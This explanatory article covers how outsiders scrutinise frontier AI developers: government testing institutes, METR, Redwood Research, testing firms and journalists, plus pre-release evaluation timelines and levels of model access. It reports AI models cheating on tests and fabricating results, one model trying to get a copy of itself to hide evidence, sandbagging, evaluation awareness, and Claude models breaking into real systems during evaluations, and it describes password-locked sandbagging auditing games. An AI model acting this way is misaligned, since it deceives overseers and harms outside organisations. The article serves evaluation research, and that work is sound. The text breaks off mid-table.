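# Outside Scrutiny of AI Developers: Independent Safety Evaluators and Investigative Journalists

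## Who examines AI developers from outside?

Researchers and officials use the term "frontier developers" for the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each company tests its own models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour and decides whether they are safe enough to release. Since about 2022, a loose collection of government institutes, nonprofits, testing firms, think tanks and journalists has emerged to check that work. They differ in what they examine and whose permission they need. In Britain and the United States, none of them can force a developer to hand over a model.

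### How developers judge their own work

A developer's internal safety team is the first to examine a new model, testing it and advising on its release and use. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes the usual procedure in two stages. The team first measures whether the model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to substantially help someone develop a biological or chemical weapon. If it does, the company adds safeguards and the team tests whether they work. The company then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

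Outsiders can follow some of this through two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in its running log, *Updates*, that at least eight companies had published one by February 2025. A system card is the developer's own report on a particular model, published with the model, which describes the tests and their results.

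Internal teams are well placed to do this work because, as the Forum points out, they know their systems and development processes in depth. The Forum treats outside assessment as a supplement to their work. But the company selling the model also chooses the tests, marks them and decides what to publish. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI and left in October 2024, said of the companies in an interview, "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

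A House of Commons committee heard much the same in 2026. Developers assured it that they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Former employees described commercial pressure, as well as contracts and financial penalties that can discourage staff from raising concerns. This doesn't prove that any particular test was dishonest, but it does mean that someone reading a system card has little way of telling whether the developer tested its model carefully or chose a test that suited it.

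### The first outside tests, and why they were not audits

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) was an early outside tester of frontier models. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard. It began as ARC Evals, the evaluation project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. OpenAI gave the group early access to GPT-4, and Anthropic worked with it on Claude. ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would become independent, and that December it took the name METR.

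METR made a point of saying that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, because some people thought it had. It also did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. Its work consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations, all under nondisclosure agreements. METR had no right or duty to disclose its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected those findings to inform the decision to release the models.

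ARC also had limited access to GPT-4. According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by METR, ARC tested several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune it, meaning train it further on chosen examples to draw out hidden abilities. ARC never had the version that OpenAI released, which had improvements relevant to the abilities ARC was testing. OpenAI itself wrote that ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make a reliable judgement, so ARC's tests did not amount to an audit that GPT-4 had passed.

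In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls for audits that go well beyond testing. Auditors would use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims, and to measure its systems and practices against relevant standards. Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank, in January 2026 to make such audits normal.

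Outsiders do at least four other things that people easily confuse with an audit. METR's log and Business Standard's profile show that METR and its partners have done all four.

| Activity | What the outsider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Sets a model tasks and measures what it can do, or what it tends to do | METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release (summary published September 2026) |
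| Red-teaming | Attacks a model, its safeguards or the systems that watch it, as an adversary would | Three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, by one employee each from METR and Redwood Research (October 2026) |
| Review of a company's report | Reads the developer's risk assessment and judges whether the evidence supports it | METR's review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report (November 2026) |
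| Investigation | Works out what happened in a particular incident | METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (2026) |
| Audit | Checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information | Pilot projects that AVERI had planned at its launch |

Re-running a developer's tests, reviewing its methods and auditing the company can each catch problems that the others miss. The Frontier Model Forum observes that an outsider who re-runs the tests may discover mistakes in how the developer ran them, but needs a near-identical version of the model and full documentation to do it. A reviewer who only reads about the methods will miss those mistakes, but may notice problems that re-running the tests would not reveal, for instance that a set of hacking exercises measures a model's skill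 at puzzles and is weak evidence of how well it could carry out real attacks. An audit is needed to check whether the company follows its own rules, because even a perfectly run evaluation of a model doesn't show that.

Audits also need a standard to check against. The Forum acknowledged in 2025 that technical standards for frontier evaluations did not exist, which made assessors' results hard to compare. AVERI staff have since helped write a first standard, AEF-1, for an association called the AI Evaluator Forum. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed one.

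### Government institutes

Britain set up the first of the two main government institutes, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it focuses on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Its researchers remove many of the restrictions found in public versions of a model, test it on hard tasks and report their findings to the developer. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI Systems* explains that the institute does not approve or ban anything.

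*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but notes that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on them to do so voluntarily.

It became clear in autumn 2026 that this goodwill depended partly on the US government. In September the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until a US review was complete. The same month, AISI disclosed in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. Asked about the institute's access, he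 acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers over model access. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had already proposed a clause in October that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms.

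The Biden administration created the American counterpart, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows a September 2026 order in which President Trump told the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026).

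The centre's work has changed less than its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is an unusual duty for a safety tester. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 assessments and had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models before public release*.

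Those assessments carry little weight, as became clear in mid-2026 when the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre is part of that department and seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that a contest among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members decided the outcome, and that the centre's evaluations had little influence. The US government can evidently stop a model, but its specialist testers have no power to do so, and neither officials nor companies have a legal duty to listen to them.

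The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), did not give outside examiners more power over developers. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber abilities serious enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. Officials finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

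The public also sees less of the centre's work than it used to. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. However, NIST's page on the centre has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, and in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) NIST asked for public comment on draft guidance for measuring how much a model helps its user.

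Cavanaugh and Camilleri count about ten other countries that have set up similar institutes. AISI shares its methods with them through an international network.

### Nonprofits, testing firms and scorekeepers

Most of the other specialist testers are small. Barnes told Business Insider that METR had around 35 employees in 2026 and was short of qualified people more than of money. It mainly studies what models can do without human help: how long a task they can complete, whether they can break into computer systems or speed up AI research, and whether they undermine the tests. Redwood Research, its partner in the OpenAI work, studies how to control models that may be untrustworthy. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their developers, SecureBio tests for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave and why.

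All of them need a developer's consent to examine anything it has not released. They can refuse a bad offer of access or publicly complain about it, but they cannot force the developer to make a better one.

Testing firms work for both clients and the public, on different terms. Gray Swan (2026), a company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, carries out private evaluations for AI developers. In December 2026 it also launched a public tracker of 17 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The company says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps full editorial control over the findings, although it developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia. Testing a released model requires no special permission, since any customer can send it questions and read its answers.

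Other firms in this market include Faculty, a British company owned by the consultancy Accenture, and Vals AI, which compares models on professional work such as law and finance. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, also builds tests for the government. Its 600-question chemistry benchmark was the first from its partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

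AVERI works on the standards and tools that auditors would need, including a graded scale of assurance. Brundage told Kahn that it was not trying to sign up the Fortune 500 as customers, and he expects existing accounting and testing firms, or new startups, to do most of the auditing. One of AVERI's researchers, Sean McGregor, has published BenchRisk, a method for rating the quality of a benchmark. An auditor with access to a company's private tests could use it to vouch for their quality without revealing their contents. AVERI needs developers' cooperation for its pilots, but not for its research.

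A few organisations score AI developers, mainly on what the companies publish. One is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, which grades developers in its AI Safety Index. These organisations don't need a developer's permission, but they can't easily check whether it follows its published policies.

Demand for outside review rose in September 2026, when the heads of several leading developers signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to maintain internal monitoring teams, commission independent assessments and set up board committees to receive the results. The accord is voluntary, and the administration has not explained how it will check compliance. The accord also made the position of the government's own testers less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI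 safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) what role government testing plays if companies are to run their own evaluations or hire outsiders.

### Journalists

That Associated Press story is another kind of outside scrutiny. Its reporter, Garance Burke, revealed in November 2026 that CAISSI's officials had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office, and that the centre had no permanent leader. Testing a model would not have uncovered this, and a centre under White House pressure was unlikely to announce it. Journalists can look into anything that reaches them, such as how a company treats employees who object, what it tells officials, how its products behave in public, or whether the official testers are free to do their job. But they can't compel answers, and the White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions.

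Evaluators and reporters differ mostly in how they get information. METR and Redwood Research could attack OpenAI's real monitoring system for three weeks because OpenAI gave them access. The Associated Press points out that companies can limit such access or do without an evaluator altogether. Reporters do not need a company's consent to publish, so a company cannot end their scrutiny by ending an agreement. But they have to work from sources, documents and publicly available products, and they can seldom run the test that would settle a question. Burke's reporting on the request from the White House, for example, relied on two former government officials, who would not be named because they feared repercussions for the staff still there.

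## What does an evaluator do before a model is released?

Outside evaluations usually happen in the last weeks before a model's release and may last only a few days. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 was one of the longer ones. METR received a first version of the model on July 10, 2025 and shared preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7. The blogger miclchen collected these dates from published documents for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checking the results.

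### From the first agreement to the system card

The developer and the outside evaluator first agree on what the evaluator will examine. The developer's internal team brings a list of risks from the company's safety framework and knows which of them the new model might affect. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company asks outside groups to run their own tests in an area such as biosecurity or cybersecurity, or to review its methods. It also asks individual experts to try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in a survey about how much it helped. The outside groups and experts sign nondisclosure agreements. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and it makes no payment conditional on the results.

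The company then delivers a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in its training. Evaluators usually reach it through an API, a connection that lets them send the model inputs and read its outputs but not inspect its internal workings. The company may also prepare special versions, such as a "helpful-only" model that answers any request, even a harmful one, so that refusals don't hide what it knows. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave some evaluators the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, and a selection of the company's own test results. The checkpoint may differ from the model that the public eventually gets. During its seven days with GPT-4.5, for example, METR tested an earlier version than the final one.

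Next, the evaluator tries to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. A low score can mean that the model can't do a task, or that the testers used it badly. Testers therefore give the model a scaffold, software that lets it use tools, run code and work through a long task in steps. The choice of scaffold can change the result. Anthropic considered Claude Opus 4 unreliable on tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR thought the model might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts, but did not think this would make it dangerous.

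Internal teams have an advantage over outside evaluators because they can retrain a model as well as prompt it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, its staff trained them further to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. OpenAI judged that outside groups generally lacked the infrastructure to repeat this, so it asked reviewers, including METR, to criticise the method instead. OpenAI changed the final training process in response and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations.

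Scoring a test requires someone to decide what counts as a success. Internal teams mostly use tests chosen in advance to fit the company's safety framework, while outsiders bring tasks the company did not design. Outsiders may also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI notes that this access helped assessors find cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, that they might otherwise have missed.

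The evaluator sends its preliminary findings to the developer's internal team, which can correct factual errors, explain odd results or fix a problem. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at AVERI, described this to NPR as a cycle of tests and fixes that comes before the release decision. There may not be time for many cycles. OpenAI released GPT-5 six days after METR shared its preliminary results. Six days would have been enough to adjust a safeguard but probably not to retrain the model.

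The company alone decides whether to release the model. Afterwards, the evaluator may publish a full report on its own website, usually once the company has reviewed the text, or its work may appear only as a paragraph in the system card.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

OpenAI gave METR fairly generous access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual restrictions), and the model's raw chain of thought (METR, 2026). OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. ARC, METR's predecessor, received much less when it tested GPT-4.

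METR set out to measure the model's "time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that a 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human, not how long the model can run. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures for earlier models: four minutes for GPT-4, three hours for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. To estimate a time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. It was already running short of hard enough tasks when it tested Opus 4.6, so the plausible range for that model was 5 to 66 hours.

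GPT-5.6 Sol added another difficulty, because METR detected more cheating from it than from any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

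METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, and got wildly different answers.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure |

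None of the three options is satisfactory. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so counting cheating as failure may understate its ability. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. That is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time human work. METR did not regard any of the numbers as a robust measurement.

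METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores. OpenAI supplied those scores, so METR's check on this question was not fully independent, though the judgement may well be right.

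OpenAI's staff had noticed the cheating too. R&D World quotes the company's system card as acknowledging that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR showed how much the cheating affected the score and considered what it implied about OpenAI's ability to notice worse behaviour. It found the openness of the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch and report this, it would probably also catch a model that was systematically seeking power. But in some of the incidents OpenAI disclosed, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR warned that if future models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection, and that no ordinary pre-release test could rule this out.

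METR has since made its tasks harder. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November. One open-ended task asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Harder tasks should help with models that have become too capable for the old ones, but they won't necessarily help with cheating. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

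### Claude Opus 5.5 and a government test

METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 covered only the use of AI to speed up AI research. In the summary it published on September 22, METR (2026) assessed whether using the new model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had API access for ten business days and used five tasks, including a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments and a low-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition in training a small language model quickly.

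Anthropic's internal team judged whether the model had crossed any threshold in the company's policies and whether it had particular alignment properties, meaning that its goals and behaviour matched what its developers intended. METR did not try to establish either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that the model was far from replacing the company's researchers, and that internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. The executive summary adds, in a single sentence, that external testing produced findings consistent with this. A reader could easily take that as outside confirmation that the model was below the threshold, but METR, at least, had not set out to verify this.

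Government institutes test models at the same stage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, covers testing by Britain's AISI on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model can attempt an attack. Anthropic also tests cyber abilities itself, so AISI provides a separate set of targets and a separate judgement. AISI's testers sometimes find behaviour unrelated to attacks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that earlier Claude models tended to refuse to help with AI safety research, especially in AISI's tests. Anthropic reported a significant improvement in Opus 4.6.

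### How much time evaluators get

The published figures don't show evaluators getting more time as models become more capable. The last row of this table comes from NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the figure for Opus 5.5 from METR, and the others from miclchen.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
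| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | About three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | SecureBio | 4 business days |

These are only the cases where someone disclosed a duration, so they may not be typical. They also cover different kinds of work. Running an existing set of biology questions takes less time than designing a new experiment, and a short test can be enough if the model differs little from its predecessor.

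Some evaluators have had too little time. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, less than two weeks before the launch. It expected that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days for Astra and reduced the scope of its work, but it ended up with only four days.

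AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is the reason the public knows that SecureBio had four days. NPR describes the standard as a set of "minimum operating conditions" that several organisations have adopted voluntarily. Evaluators that follow it publish their answers to a list of questions about the conditions of the evaluation and their conflicts of interest. Readers can then consider details such as how much time an evaluator had when deciding how much weight to give the results.

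Under AEF-1, evaluating a substantially new system often requires at least 20 business days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the same figure for most systemic risks. SecureBio had a fifth of that time with Astra. Even METR's access to GPT-5, the longest that miclchen found documented among recent models, was somewhat shorter than 20 business days.

A disclosure can embarrass a company that rushes its evaluators, but it can't give them more time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release, and he expects this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, blamed the companies' bargaining power.

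### Reviewing the company's own risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues, claim by claim, that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of them, and its reviews became more critical between October 2025 and November 2026.

The October 2025 review dealt with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in public use. Anthropic had argued that these models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It listed nine ways this could happen, such as planting hidden flaws in code or poisoning the training data of future models. It then made three general claims that counted against all of them:

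1. Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks.
2. It could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable from one conversation to the next.

METR read the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and followed up in writing and in calls with staff. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. The reviewers then judged how rigorous the argument for each claim was, whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, and whether they agreed.

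METR agreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the first claim but only "mostly" agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that a model might act on a bad goal without writing it down. Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of what METR called "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, and the tests in the report might not reveal it. METR thought this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited abilities.

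Anthropic revised its report during the review. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the remaining issues were new, so Anthropic dealt with more issues than the difference between the two counts. It also added to the public version some details METR had requested about how the models differed from earlier ones.

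METR had more reservations about the report on Claude Opus 4.6, which it reviewed in March 2026. It again agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 very probably could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tests for unwanted goals and behaviour. METR knew the assessment had missed some less serious misbehaviour, and reasoned that it could have missed other things too.

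METR also found little evidence that established an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic had relied mainly on a small survey of its employees, and METR doubted that this would reliably catch a worrying new ability. Anthropic also privately told METR about methodological problems in one of its experiments, which tested whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without being noticed. The corrected result would probably have made the model look less capable, but METR came away slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

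METR added that its confidence rested partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but the company could not have had it when deciding whether to release the model.

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, based on very different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on extensive private data. It accepted that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold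 for automated research.

That second review came out of an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already.

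Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had cited outside testing to support its view that there was no sustained doubling. METR's longer investigation covered several models that Anthropic was using internally and had not released, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. Still, testing one model through an API for ten days was evidently a poor way to find out how fast the company was progressing.

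### What a test before release can miss

Some models can tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has found its models do this in some scenarios, and that it accepts they may do so more consistently than its researchers believe. A model could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on, a test of dangerous abilities, either because a person had instructed it to or because looking weaker would improve its chances of release.

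Models' ability to recognise tests is a problem for both outside evaluators and developers' internal teams. METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. In its March review, METR also objected to Anthropic's reliance on honeypots, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. It expected that models could recognise these as artificial, and wanted deeper investigation of how this affected the results. Anthropic has been trying to make its tests more realistic, but says its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect, so it can't be sure how well this is working. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching.

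Even a model that behaves naturally during a test may behave differently outside it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize results beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluations, said that this gets harder as testers move from a single model to a system of several AI agents, because each addition brings new sources of variation.

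A pre-release test can also come too late. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release, when a company's own staff are already using or testing them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. One case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic did not release until February.

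Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January case. Its staff found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. AISI had a separate incident while testing Claude Mythos 5. An evaluation can therefore cause harm itself if the testers fail to contain the model, and asking only whether a model is safe to release is of little use if it has already broken into someone's computer.

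Evaluators know most of this and still think the work is worthwhile. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is hard to name better evidence that is available before release. Despite his doubts, Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not pursuing some very long-term goal. More time and deeper access would improve rushed tests like SecureBio's, but would help less with evaluation awareness, since a model that recognises a test will probably still recognise it when evaluators have more time.

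## How much access does a reviewer need?

The access a reviewer needs depends on what they want to conclude. Anyone who can send a model questions can show that it is dangerous, because one harmful success is enough evidence. Showing that a model can't do something, or that it isn't hiding an ability, is much harder because a low score has several possible explanations. Each extra kind of access lets the reviewer rule some of them out.

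*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to the model itself into three grades. With black-box access, a reviewer can only send inputs and read outputs. With grey-box access, the reviewer can also fine-tune the model and see some of its workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access includes the rest, such as the activations, which are the values a model computes while handling an input, and the gradients, which show how small changes would alter its output. A reviewer may also want to read training and deployment records and talk to the people who built the model.

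### Testing one claim with six kinds of access

Suppose a developer claims that its model does not hide its abilities, and points to the model's low score on a hacking test. A reviewer with black-box access can give the model a different hacking test and check its answers for signs of deliberate failure. If the score is low again and the reviewer finds no such signs, the reviewer can conclude that the model did badly on both tests and that nothing in its answers looked suspicious.

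That is weak evidence, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found. Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI split into two teams. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team, of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to find those two by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using one white-box method. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three normal models.

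The first team had tried to make detection difficult. It trained the underperforming models to imitate a weaker model's real answers, so their mistakes looked natural. It also gave the models that weren't sandbagging odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which made them look suspicious. A model that had picked up sandbagging by accident might be easier to catch.

The model may have scored low on hacking because it refused to answer the questions or because the developer's filters blocked them. The reviewer can rule out both explanations if a helpful-only version also does badly with the filters switched off. The two versions were trained differently, though, so findings about one may not fully apply to the other.

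The raw chain of thought may show whether the model planned to fail. If it contains no such plan, the reviewer can report that the model didn't write down an intention to underperform. This check would miss a model that has learned to underperform without reasoning about it. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to do this, so reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed them.

Deeper access also lets the reviewer use probes and fine-tuning. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the model's activations associated with, for example, deception. In the game, probes correctly pointed to one of the underperforming models across many tests, but they also reacted to double negatives from the innocent models. In a second round, the searching team had 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question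 was enough to restore the underperforming models to their full ability. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes improved the innocent ones.

Fine-tuning is therefore more informative when it fails to raise the score. If the hacking score rises, the model may have been hiding the skill or may have just learned it. If the score stays low, the model is probably not hiding much. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperforms for its own reasons may be harder to unlock than one trained to respond to a password. They also tested only ten models, including five easier ones in a trial game, too few to estimate how often any method works.

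Records can help explain why the score is low. If the developer filtered hacking material out of the training data, it is more believable that the model lacks the skill. If an earlier checkpoint did much better, the developer needs to explain the drop. Deployment records help establish whether customers use the version the reviewer tested. If the records raise no unexplained discrepancies, the reviewer can say that the model's history is consistent with its score.

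Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want reviewers to ask staff how the company makes decisions in practice and to compare the answers with its policies. For the hacking claim, a reviewer could ask how hard the internal safety team tried to draw out the skill, and whether anyone had seen higher scores that the company left out.

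After all six steps, the reviewer could report finding no hidden hacking ability in the model's answers, reasoning or activations, or after fine-tuning, and no reason in the records or interviews to expect any. This would not be proof, because staff can be mistaken or loyal to their employer and records can be incomplete, but it would be a much firmer conclusion than "the model did badly on both tests".

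### Access levels for the EU's code of practice

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each a package of model access, information and time. They match these levels to the code's references to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, though the EU has not set out this interpretation itself. They don't list what a reviewer must take on trust at each level, but much of it can be inferred from what the level leaves out.

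| Level | Access and information | Time | What the reviewer takes on trust | What the reviewer could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
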